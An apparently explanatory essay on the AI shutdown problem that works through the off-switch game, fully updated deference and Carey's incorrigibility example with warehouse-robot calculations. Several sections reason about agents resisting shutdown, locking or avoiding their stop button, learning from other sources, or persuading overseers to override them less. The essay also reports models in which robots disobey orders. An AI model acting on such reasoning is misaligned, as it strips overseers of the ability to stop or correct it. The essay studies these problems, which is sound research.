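# Interruption versus correction: what an AI system loses when a shutdown command tells it nothing about human intent

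## What a stop command can do to a machine

A stop command is any human signal that halts an AI system, whether a button, a message, or a person taking over the controls. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviews forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and finds binding stopping requirements in only seven.

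Current AI models mostly stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded tasks and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. When the models could check that a request was genuine, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks, though no model complied in every scenario. Such tests record whether the system halts, but not what else the stop does to it, and designs differ a good deal on that. Some researchers want the system to treat the command as evidence about what people want and learn from it, though it may draw the wrong lesson. Others want the command to halt the system and teach it nothing, in which case it may repeat the same mistake after a restart.

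### Agents, rewards and beliefs

An agent, in this literature, is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a robot, or a language model working through a programming task. Its policy is its rule for choosing the next action, given what it has observed so far. A reward function is the rule that scores outcomes for it. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its policy by trial and error, it searches for the policy with the highest expected total of rewards, and later rewards usually count for less:

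r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less each reward counts than the one before it.

An AI system's reward function may differ from what people want. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes a boat-racing agent that went in circles and crashed into obstacles because a subtle error in its reward function gave it more reward for this than for winning the race.

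Some agents also have beliefs, which here are probabilities for the ways the world might be. An observation raises the probability of whatever made it likely and lowers the probability of whatever made it unlikely. Wet pavement, for example, is good evidence of rain unless something else, such as a nearby fountain, could have wet it. An agent can have beliefs about the weather or the position of a box. In some designs it also has beliefs about the reward function itself, meaning what it ought to aim at.

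### The shutdown problem

An agent can have a reason to protect itself even if nobody programmed it to. A robot without power earns no further reward, so a policy that keeps the power on will usually score higher than one that lets it go off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's short version of the argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

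Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue more generally in *Corrigibility* that an agent maximising almost any utility function (a scoring rule for outcomes, much like a reward function) has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. The shutdown problem is how to design an agent without that incentive. They want the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, but it should neither prevent nor cause the press. Any agents it builds should also obey the button, and it should otherwise do its job. This is easy with simple machines but becomes hard once an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, talking its programmers out of pressing the button, or building a copy of itself that has no button.

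*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) treats the shutdown problem as a small model of a larger one, which is how to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) addresses one part of the larger problem, which is how to ensure that a machine that learns does not learn to avoid interruptions after people interrupt it.

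The scope of the argument from self-preservation is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying switched on can serve one of an agent's goals and damage another. An agent that gives some weight to human preferences might well shut down on request. The argument therefore needs a further assumption about which goals agents will have and how they will weigh them. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that has picked up something foul on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than drop it, but its preference reverses when its owner tells it to drop it. A shutdown request could change an AI system's preference in the same way, since it is a credible sign that carrying on will turn out badly. This is a fair objection to the claim that nearly every agent will resist shutdown, but it assumes that the request affects what the agent believes or cares about,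 which depends on how engineers build the agent.

### One signal, two lessons

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, begins with a robot in a warehouse. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then the owner has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward for the trip. Counting only the reward at the end of each trip, the average for outdoor work is 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. A robot that learns from its rewards will therefore tend to stay inside. The owner never wanted that, because carrying boxes in is the more important job even with the shutdowns.

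Now suppose the owner also presses stop on some dry days, after noticing that the rough ground on the outdoor route is jolting the boxes and breaking the goods. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each box that arrives, even if the goods inside are broken. The owner uses the same button for rain and for breakage. After a stop for rain, the robot should take the same route again when the weather clears, but after a stop for breakage, it should find another route or leave the boxes where they are until someone has found one.

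A stop can do three things to this robot:

- It halts the trip under way.
- It may change the robot's belief about what its owner wants, for example by lowering the probability that a delivered box is worth 1 whatever its condition.
- It may change what the robot does next time.

An interruption halts the robot but leaves its estimate of what is worth doing unchanged. A correction is a stop, or a richer human input such as a stated reason or a demonstration, that the robot uses to change what it will do in future.

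In a correction, a change of belief normally leads to a change of behaviour, but either can occur without the other. A single stop might slightly lower the robot's estimate of the outdoor route and still leave that route as the best option. Learning what its owner wants also changes the robot's behaviour only if its goal depends on what the owner wants. Soares and colleagues observe that an agent can find out that its programmers meant to give it a different goal and, by default, still have reason to stop them from making the change, because the change would be bad according to its current goal. Similarly, the warehouse robot could in principle learn that its owner minds about breakages and go on delivering broken goods, since its reward function counts only the number of boxes delivered.

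In Orseau and Armstrong's rain example, by contrast, the robot changes its behaviour without learning anything about the owner's wishes. It has learned only that stops reduce the reward from working outdoors, much as a locked gate would, and by the same calculation it would do better to leave by a door that the owner cannot see. Safe interruptibility, the property that a learning system comes to act as if it would never be interrupted again, is meant to prevent this failure.

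Published work does not always distinguish interruption from correction. Soares and colleagues call shutdown "a brute form of correction", which makes sense if one includes the people involved. They note that when programmers find a bug in a present system, they can stop the program and modify it however they like. An engineer then learns from the stop and changes the machine by hand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. That should make a stop harder to evade, but it also means that the stop need not reach whatever part of the system holds its beliefs.

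Whether a designer should want interruptions or corrections depends heavily on whether the operator has specified the right reward function. Orseau and Armstrong assume the operator has. A stop then gives the robot no new information about what the owner wants, so the robot loses nothing by not learning from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people cannot write down correctly what they want. Their off-switch game is a simple model in which a robot chooses between acting, switching itself off and letting a human decide. The robot treats the human's decision as evidence of what the human wants. Orseau and Armstrong's assumption fits the warehouse owner on wet days, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assumption fits on some of the dry ones.

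Everitt and colleagues group proposed solutions to the shutdown problem into indifference, ignorance and uncertainty. Indifference adjusts the agent's rewards so that it has no stake in whether it is stopped. Under ignorance, the agent behaves as if it will never be stopped. Both approaches produce interruptions. Under uncertainty, the agent is unsure of its reward function and treats a stop command as evidence that being off is better than continuing, which makes corrections possible.

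### Why a correction needs a model of people

To get a correction out of a stop, the robot needs an estimate of how likely its owner is to press the button in each case. Suppose it starts with a probability of 20% that the route is harming the goods, and expects its owner to stop nine out of ten harmful trips. Suppose it also expects the owner to stop half of the harmless ones, because of the rain. After a stop, the probability of harm becomes

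(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58,

or about 31%. With an owner who stops only one harmless trip in ten, the same press of the same button would raise it to about 69%. And with an owner who stops harmful and harmless trips equally often, it would stay at 20%, and the robot would learn as much from the stop as from a power cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point with lightning, which can also switch a robot off but does so without regard to whether the robot was doing good or harm.

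The figures for how often the owner presses stop are a tiny human model, meaning whatever in a system predicts or explains human behaviour. Some such model is unavoidable if a system is to learn from a stop. Everitt and colleagues report a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without assumptions about how a person's choices are irrational, a system can learn nothing about the person's reward function from those choices. So the difference between interruption and correction matters most for systems that engineers deliberately build without models of people. Such a system can halt on command, but it cannot tell a stop for rain from a stop for breakage or estimate how probable each is.

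In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant give reasons for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, without models of people. Their main concern is with checking its work. Suppose an AGI designs a transit system for a new city and people inspect the plans. If the AGI has no model of people, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it has one, it may fit the plan to what inspectors approve of, and the inspection will fail wherever that differs from what is good. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. They think a system that mistakenly pursues the exact opposite of its objective does less harm if the objective concerns puzzles than if it concerns human preferences, and that the very worst outcomes depend on information about people. A system that can predict which mistakes people will make and which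 loopholes they will overlook can also manipulate them more easily. And if a system has an accurate record of what people value, outsiders can threaten those things to control it. More speculatively, a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might contain something that pursues its own ends, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect the added risk of the latter to be small.

The main objection is that a system without human models would not be much use. People want only a few of the things a capable machine could do, and picking those out takes a lot of information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. They say it is unclear how to specify desired behaviour in complex domains without human models, and that even a task as abstract as solving puzzles contains traces of whoever set the puzzles. They count safely interruptible agents among existing work that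 avoids human models, but the objection applies there too. Safe interruptibility governs how an agent responds to being stopped, but the agent still needs a reward function, which has to come from people somehow.

The objection seems strongest for a general-purpose assistant. It is weaker for a machine with a narrow job like carrying boxes, because the owner can describe nearly all of the task in terms of boxes, although that description leaves out the broken goods. For today's large language models, it may already be too late to choose whether they model people. Kumar and Garrabrant expected systems trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop models of people than systems trained in computer-generated worlds, and language models learn from huge amounts of human text. They probably have what they need to guess why they were stopped, but whether that guess changes their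 behavior depends on their design and training.

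## How a stop becomes evidence about what people want

The off-switch game has two players, a human and a robot, and covers a single decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept it simple, like the prisoner's dilemma, so that it could represent more complicated situations. It is an assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share a goal but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer the goal from what the person does.

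The robot has an action in mind. Write U for the value of that action to the human, positive if the human is better off with it than without it and negative if worse off. The human knows U. The robot has only a belief about it, meaning a probability for each value that U might have. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to object. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this. The result is worth U.
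- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then either lets the action proceed, which is worth U, or presses the off switch, which is worth 0.

All of these payoffs go to the human, and the robot's goal is to maximize them. It gets nothing extra for staying on.

What waiting is worth depends on how the human decides. Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action proceed when its value is U, so that 1 − π(U) is the likelihood of a stop. Waiting then has an expected value of E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the robot's belief. If the robot leaves the human out of it, the best it can do is to act when the average value of U is positive and switch itself off when it is negative, which gives max{E[U], 0}. The robot's incentive to defer is the difference between the two:

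Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

If Δ is positive, the robot does best by waiting. If Δ is negative, it does best by deciding alone.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a trip by the warehouse robot's outdoor route is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.7, and −20 with probability 0.3, when the rough ground ruins the goods. Setting off without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot waits, and the owner knows which kind of trip it is and stops only the bad ones, the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so Δ = 7 − 1 = 6.

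### Why waiting for a rational human never loses

A rational human, in this game, lets the action proceed when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. If U is positive, the robot gets U whether it acts or waits, since the human will not press the switch. If U is negative, waiting gets the robot 0, which beats acting and equals switching itself off. Waiting therefore does at least as well as either alternative for every value of U, and so also on average, whatever probabilities the robot starts with. This means that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, which is the first half of Theorem 1 in *The Off-Switch Game*.

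The second half is that Δ is strictly positive if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Waiting is then better than acting because U might be negative, and better than switching off because U might be positive. Δ is the smaller of these two advantages. In the warehouse, waiting avoids an expected 6 in damage compared with acting and gains an expected 7 compared with switching off, so Δ is 6.

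The argument holds even for a robot that is nearly sure it is right, although the incentive to ask becomes small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses Stuart Russell's example of an assistant called Rob, who is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, with all values equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, and the averages are 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking. Rob should still ask, unless asking would bother Alice by more than the half unit it gains.

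Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their reasoning is exactly analogous to a theorem in decision theory, which holds that free information never has negative expected value. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering A. J. Ayer's puzzle about why we should prefer to act on more evidence when a probability based on less evidence may be just as correct relative to that evidence. Frank Ramsey had already proved a version in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

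Suppose you can choose an action now, or make a free observation and choose afterwards. Let g(j,k) be the probability of observing result k, multiplied by the expected value of action j given that result. Someone who chooses now must pick one action to cover all the results, while someone who chooses later can pick the best action for each. The theorem is that

Σₖ maxⱼ g(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(j,k),

and it holds because a person who has seen the result can always go ahead and do what they would have done anyway. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best whatever the result. In the warehouse, the possible results are a press and no press. Setting off contributes 7 through the cases with no press and −6 through the cases with a press, while switching off contributes 0 through both. The left side is 7 + 0 and the right side is 7 − 6.

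In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. One is that making the observation does not alter the situation. Skyrms gives a counterexample from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is dry. Another assumption is that the decision maker is certain to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. The off-switch game makes a version of the first assumption, since an action is worth the same whether the robot takes it alone or after getting permission. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) points out that this lets the robot get human feedback without any loss, and that the human in the game knows everything the robot knows.

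Neth thinks the analogy with Good's theorem is imperfect, and this seems right. Good's theorem is about someone who learns something and then decides. A robot that waits in the off-switch game also learns something, but it hands the decision to the human. Handing it over makes no difference if the human is rational, because a robot that had seen the human's choice would make the same one. It can make a difference when the human makes mistakes.

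### Why lightning gives no reason to wait

Suppose the warehouse owner decides by flipping a coin. Half of the good trips and half of the bad ones go ahead, so waiting is worth 0.5, compared with 1 for setting off without asking, and Δ is −0.5. The robot loses 0.5 because it has to abide by the result. If it could watch the coin and then decide for itself, it could ignore the coin and lose nothing, and Good's theorem would hold.

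The same is true of any stop that comes at random. If the action proceeds with a fixed probability p, whatever its value, waiting is worth p × E[U]. That lies between 0 and E[U], so waiting can at most equal the better of the two, as it does when E[U] is exactly zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the result that Soares and colleagues reached with indifference methods, which at best produced a robot with no preference either way. By the same reasoning, a robot that expects its work to be worthwhile on average has reason to prevent random stops, for example by fitting a lightning rod.

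Uncertainty about what people want gives a robot no reason to keep its off switch unless it can also learn something from the switch. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if the average of the candidate functions were the true one. For example, a robot that thinks the trip has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20, and expects never to learn which, behaves like a robot that is sure the trip is worth 1. A person's decision to stop the robot, unlike a lightning strike that shuts it down, is evidence about U, the trip's value to that person, because the probability of the decision depends on U.

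Theorem 2 in *The Off-Switch Game* measures how much that dependence is worth. It assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². Then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, and C means the human presses the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, and C means the human lets the action go ahead. The product |μ|Pr(C) is the average loss from these overrides if they happened equally often but at random, because each would replace the robot's best guess with an option that is worse by |μ|.

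The other product, σ²E[π′], is what the human's knowledge adds. The term π′ is the slope of the human's policy, or how fast the probability of letting the action proceed rises as the action gets better. The slope is zero for lightning. It is negative on average for someone who tends to stop the better actions and allow the worse ones, and the robot never gains by waiting for such a person. The variance σ² measures how much the robot has left to learn. If it is close to zero, even an excellent judge can add very little.

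The formula follows from the fact that the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. So E[π(U)U] equals μE[π(U)] plus the covariance between the human's decision and the value of the action. For a normal distribution, that covariance is σ²E[π′]. The same split works for beliefs that are not normal if we keep the covariance instead of replacing it with σ²E[π′]. It gives the following figures for the warehouse.

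| How the owner decides | Value of waiting | Added by the owner's knowledge | Cost of the same stops at random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops every bad trip and no good ones | 7 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Stops 90% of bad trips and 10% of good ones | 5.7 | 5.04 | 0.34 | 4.7 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

### People who sometimes get it wrong

An owner who stops 90% of bad trips and 10% of good ones is more realistic than one who is always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such people as noisily rational, with the policy

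π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

so that mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. The number β sets how noisy the person is. At β = 0 the person is perfectly rational, and as β grows the person comes closer to flipping a coin. A warehouse owner with β = 10 would stop about 88% of the trips worth −20 and about 27% of those worth +10.

"The Off-Switch Game" plots Δ, the robot's incentive to let the human decide whether to switch it off. The plots show that the robot should wait for the human when it is unsure and the human judges well, and decide alone when it is nearly sure and the human judges badly. The paper's example of the second case is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The right action for the car is quite clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the paper argues that offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

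Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that normal beliefs and this particular pattern of mistakes are often unnatural assumptions. Their own version needs five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good and when it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. Waiting is then worth the average gain from good actions that the human allows, less the average loss from bad actions that the human fails to stop. (The statement of their main theorem has the wrong probability in its last term, but the proof has the right one.) For the warehouse this gives

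0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7,

which is the second row of the table.

The same approach shows how good a judge the owner has to be. If the owner stops a fraction c of the bad trips and a fraction f of the good ones, waiting is better than setting off alone whenever 6c is greater than 7f. Waiting is therefore only just better if the owner stops 60% of bad trips and 50% of good ones. This threshold is low because the robot's own best guess is hardly better than doing nothing. It would be higher if the route were more valuable or the robot had better reason to trust the route.

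Five numbers are enough for the warehouse because every good trip there has one fixed value and every bad trip has another. When the stakes vary, relying on those numbers can mean undervaluing the human's judgment. A noisily rational person makes most of their mistakes on things that matter little, so they are a better judge than the error rate alone suggests.

### What one stop does to the robot's belief

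So far the question has been whether the robot should wait. Suppose it does, and the owner, who stops 90% of bad trips and 10% of good ones, presses stop. Of all trips, 27% are bad and get stopped (0.3 × 0.9), and 7% are good and get stopped anyway (0.7 × 0.1). After a stop, the probability that the route is bad is therefore

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79,

up from 0.30. The expected value of taking the route unsupervised falls from 1 to about −13.8. With these beliefs the robot would switch itself off even if the button had no power over it, and this is how the stop comes to be a correction. If the stop were only an interruption, the robot would still put the value of the route at 1 after a restart and would have the same reason as before to set off.

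The robot also learns when no stop comes. If the owner looks at the plan and lets it go ahead, the probability that the route is bad drops to about 0.05, and the expected value of the trip rises to about 8.6. Averaged over both outcomes, the probability is still 0.30, as Bayes' rule requires, so the robot may expect its estimate to change but cannot expect it to rise or fall on average.

After a single stop, there is still some chance that the owner was mistaken. If the robot proposed the same route again, and the owner judged it afresh with the same error rates, proposing and waiting would still be worth about 0.26, slightly more than switching off. The game has no penalty for asking, so even a small chance of a mistake makes it worth asking again. A modest penalty for taking up the owner's time, or some useful work to do indoors, would be enough to make the robot stop proposing the route.

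The off-switch game has only one decision, so it ends before any of this can matter. Tong (2026) works out a version with many rounds in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*. In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf and either goes ahead or asks an operator, who can trust it or override it. After each round, both use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on everything they have both observed. The robot sees whether the shelf collapsed but not how much the operator minded, so its main evidence about the operator's values comes from overrides, which can happen only in rounds when it asked. A robot that always went ahead could learn a lot about shelves without learning anything about what the operator wants.

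### What the calculation needs

Before any button is pressed, the robot needs a prior, meaning a probability for each thing the human might want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a designer might base it on market research on likely customers. The prior strongly affects what the robot concludes from a stop. If the robot had started out thinking that only 5% of such routes were bad, the same stop by the same owner would have raised that probability to just 32%, and the expected value of the route would have stayed slightly above zero, at about 0.4. If it had started at exactly 0%, no number of stops would have changed its belief.

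The robot also needs to know how likely the person is to stop a good action and how likely they are to stop a bad one. These likelihoods are the human model from the warehouse example with rain. The stop itself doesn't supply them, so the designer has to put them in or the robot has to learn them from other observations of the same person. Other kinds of feedback, such as a spoken objection, need their own likelihoods.

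Finally, the calculation assumes that a person sent the signal. Suppose the robot knows that a loose wire triggers the stop circuit on 20% of trips, good or bad, and that the owner behaves as before on the rest. A stop now raises the probability that the route is bad to about 58% instead of 79%. The robot halts the same way in both cases, so someone watching could not tell from the halt how much it had learned.

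Real systems cannot do these calculations exactly because people might want too many different things. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) in an interview that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis. He thought the inference methods of the time could not track uncertainty about human goals at the level a dangerously capable system would need. He also thought that building a system as the solution to an assistance game would not by itself do much to reduce existential risk.

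A robot may defer even if it estimates its uncertainty only roughly. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove similar results for a robot that learns what a person wants from examples of their choices. They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, to compare four ways the robot could learn from them. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. The other three methods kept track of uncertainty, and robots using them did defer, with little difference between the methods. The problems were small and the preferences invented, but the results suggest that a robot needs some measure of its own uncertainty more than it needs an exact one.

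### The cost of extra doubt

A robot that is less certain about what people want has more reason to wait, so a designer might want to make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the drawbacks of doing this. They imagine a designer who builds a robot for customers the designer has never met. The designer knows how much the value of the action varies from one customer to the next, and the robot will get a noisy estimate of that value from its own customer. The designer could make the robot less certain by programming it to treat this estimate as less reliable than it is.

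In their calculations, making the robot more uncertain does raise Δ, but the robot produces the most value for the customer when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. They conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident about the value of its actions and ineffective if it is underconfident.

Extra doubt would do no harm if the human were always right and had only one proposal to judge, because waiting would then be the best option however uncertain the robot was. When the human can make mistakes, a robot that ignores good evidence will leave decisions to the human that it would have got right itself. Extra doubt also does harm when the robot has to choose what to propose. A robot that discounts what it knows about the human is likely to propose the wrong thing, and in this game the human can refuse a bad proposal but cannot suggest a better one. Hadfield-Menell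 and colleagues found that the more actions the robot had to choose from, the more value it lost for a given incentive to wait.

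## When the evidence in a stop runs out or misleads

A robot in the off-switch game accepts a stop because it expects the stop to be informative, so its reason to obey depends on how good that information is. Waiting and acting at once differ only when the human would press stop. In those cases, waiting yields 0 and acting yields U, the action's value to the human. Waiting is therefore better exactly when U is negative on average across those cases. If the robot would still expect the action to do good after a stop, it does better by acting without asking.

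Take the warehouse owner who stops 90% of bad trips, each worth −20, and 10% of good ones, each worth +10. If b is the robot's probability that the route is bad, waiting beats acting when

0.9 × 20 × b > 0.1 × 10 × (1 − b),

which means when b is above 1/19, or about 5.3%. The robot started at 30%. If the owner looks at the plan once and lets it go ahead, b drops to about 4.5%, and the robot no longer has a reason to ask about that route. Suppose the owner then looks at the plan afresh, with the same error rates, and presses stop. That takes b back up to 30%, where the trip is still worth 1 on average, so the robot would rather carry on.

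### When the robot is sure

The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, shrinks along with its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a robot with no uncertainty, waiting is an optimal choice only if the human is rational. Even with a rational human, the robot gains nothing by waiting, and if the human might stop a good action, it has a reason not to wait. They do not find this surprising, since such a robot knows exactly what it is supposed to do. This is reassuring only if the robot is right, because a robot that is certain but wrong makes the same calculation.

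A robot can also lose its reason to wait while it is still unsure, if it has another way to find out what it wants to know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of their model, in which the human at the switch is the only source of information. With other sources available, they say, the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Suppose the warehouse robot could lock its stop button and consult customers' complaints, which show correctly 95% of the time whether a route is good or bad. That plan is worth

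0.7 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.05 × 20 = 6.35,

compared with 5.7 for waiting for the owner. Asking the owner as well would not help. Once the complaints favour the route, the probability that it is bad is only about 2%, which is below the 5.3% threshold.

Eliezer Yudkowsky turns this into a general objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. In his example, an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is the right one and that people know which. It has started to pursue one of them when it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It infers that it has picked the wrong one, and that the programmers will pursue the right one reasonably well once it is off. If it can only carry on or shut down, it prefers to shut down, even if it thinks people are much less capable than it is. But it may also be able to avoid shutdown, watch people until it knows which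 function is right, and then pursue that function itself. It expects this to go better than leaving the job to people. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Yudkowsky argues that trying to limit what the AI can learn also fails. If people's behaviour shows which candidate function is right, the AI can learn by watching them. If their behaviour shows nothing, because what they do is fairly good under every remaining candidate, the AI can probably find something better under all of them. If no observation could ever settle the question, the AI maximizes the average of the candidates.

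None of this would matter if the AI were sure to learn the right answer, but guaranteeing that would require solving the whole alignment problem. Yudkowsky notes that, as of 2017, critics had immediately refuted every formal proposal for a starting point that would lead an AI to the right answer. The worry is therefore about an AI that has learned all it can from a flawed starting point and resists attempts to replace it. The argument is weaker for a system that can learn only from people who remain free to stop it. Tong's warehouse robot, for instance, learns about its operator's values mainly from being overridden.

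Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes what happens once learning is over. Clark calls an agent settled if it sees no corrective value in being overridden, either as evidence about its goal or as a way of catching its own mistakes. Such an agent expects to achieve X* − d, where X* is how well it expects to do without overrides and d is its expected loss from them. Other things being equal, d rises with the probability of an override, so a settled agent has a reason to make overrides less likely, whatever its goal. Clark concedes that this is nearly true by definition.

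The definition is useful mainly for the agents it leaves out. A robot may know exactly what its owner wants and still find a stop useful because it prevents the robot from driving into a wall it cannot see. A stop is worthless to the robot only if it also thinks it will carry out the goal without errors that people could catch. Clark also argues that a good goal may not remove the incentive to avoid being stopped. An agent that values human welfare has no reason to get rid of humanity, but it could still gain by persuading the few people who control the override to use it less, or by making itself indispensable to them. This does not follow if the agent counts people's control over their own affairs as part of their welfare, at least when it treats losing that control as a loss to everyone and not only to the few it has persuaded. Clark says people disagree about how common settled agents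 are in practice.

### When the design contains a mistake

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI that is uncertain about the wrong question. The AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. It could learn a lot from people about colours, but none of that would make it stop producing paperclips.

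*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the type of assistance game that includes the off-switch game.) The robot can take a safe action, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The robot does not account for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

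The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever it believes about θ. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can make up, since no outcome is worth more than 2.

Giving the human a shutdown command, worth 0, does not help. The faulty robot expects a sensible person to let it continue whether θ is 0 or 1. It assumes that people choose at random less than 1% of the time, and it attributes the command to such a choice. Since this random choice is equally likely for either value of θ, the robot learns nothing about θ from the command. It ignores the command even though it is still uncertain, applies Bayes' rule correctly, and tries to maximize what it takes to be the human's reward.

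Carey then considers a robot whose code forces it to shut down on command. The human can order the safe action first and then a shutdown. A working robot obeys the first order and scores 1, while a faulty one ignores it, has to shut down, and scores 0, so the average is 0.9. This protection disappears if the faulty robot can take a route on which the shutdown command does not work. Carey concludes that the command should go to a small, separate module that engineers can check thoroughly, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or avoid it. Indifference methods aim to remove that incentive, so that the system obeys whether or not the command gives it information.

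Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks obedience need not be this fragile. In a 2017 essay also called *Corrigibility*, he argues that a machine can predict, without a very accurate model of people, that someone who presses the off button wants it to turn off. The machine he describes acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about how the machine behaves. It turns off because the overseer wants it off, and does not have to work out whether its current task is good or bad.

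This is a good answer to the problem of certainty, because the more such a machine learns about its overseer, the surer it should be that a press means "off". It also deals with many errors in the human model, since a robot that is badly wrong about breakages could still be right about the button. It does not deal with every error in Carey's example, because a machine could correctly predict that its overseer wants it off and then do the opposite due to a misplaced minus sign. Christiano also concedes that learned obedience is not enough to protect against failures of the learning itself, for instance in unfamiliar situations.

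The reply does not defend the off-switch game either, because it concerns a different design. Christiano himself criticises CIRL, arguing that a slight difference between the values a machine infers and those its overseer would endorse on reflection could make the two adversaries. His own design also has a drawback. A self-driving car that acts on its passenger's immediate wishes will stop when a toddler presses the off button, since the toddler probably does want it to stop.

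### When people give bad orders

A robot may serve a person better by disobeying some orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a model in which a human gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed or distance, and only the human knows the weights. They prove that the best possible robot follows every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes mistakes, a robot that estimates the weights from all the orders so far, and sometimes disobeys as a result, can do better than one that always obeys, because occasional mistakes matter less in a long record.

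In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. When the human made more mistakes, the robot took longer to learn but eventually gained more by disobeying.

All of this assumes that the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model lacks some feature people care about is less obedient than it should be, and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. For example, a warehouse robot that tracks only distance, time and the number of boxes cannot represent its owner's dislike of broken goods. It will explain the owner's stops as well as it can with those three features and treat any it can't explain as mistakes. Adding irrelevant features makes the robot more obedient, and it can still outperform one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving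 robots models with too many features rather than too few, and erring on the side of obedience for now.

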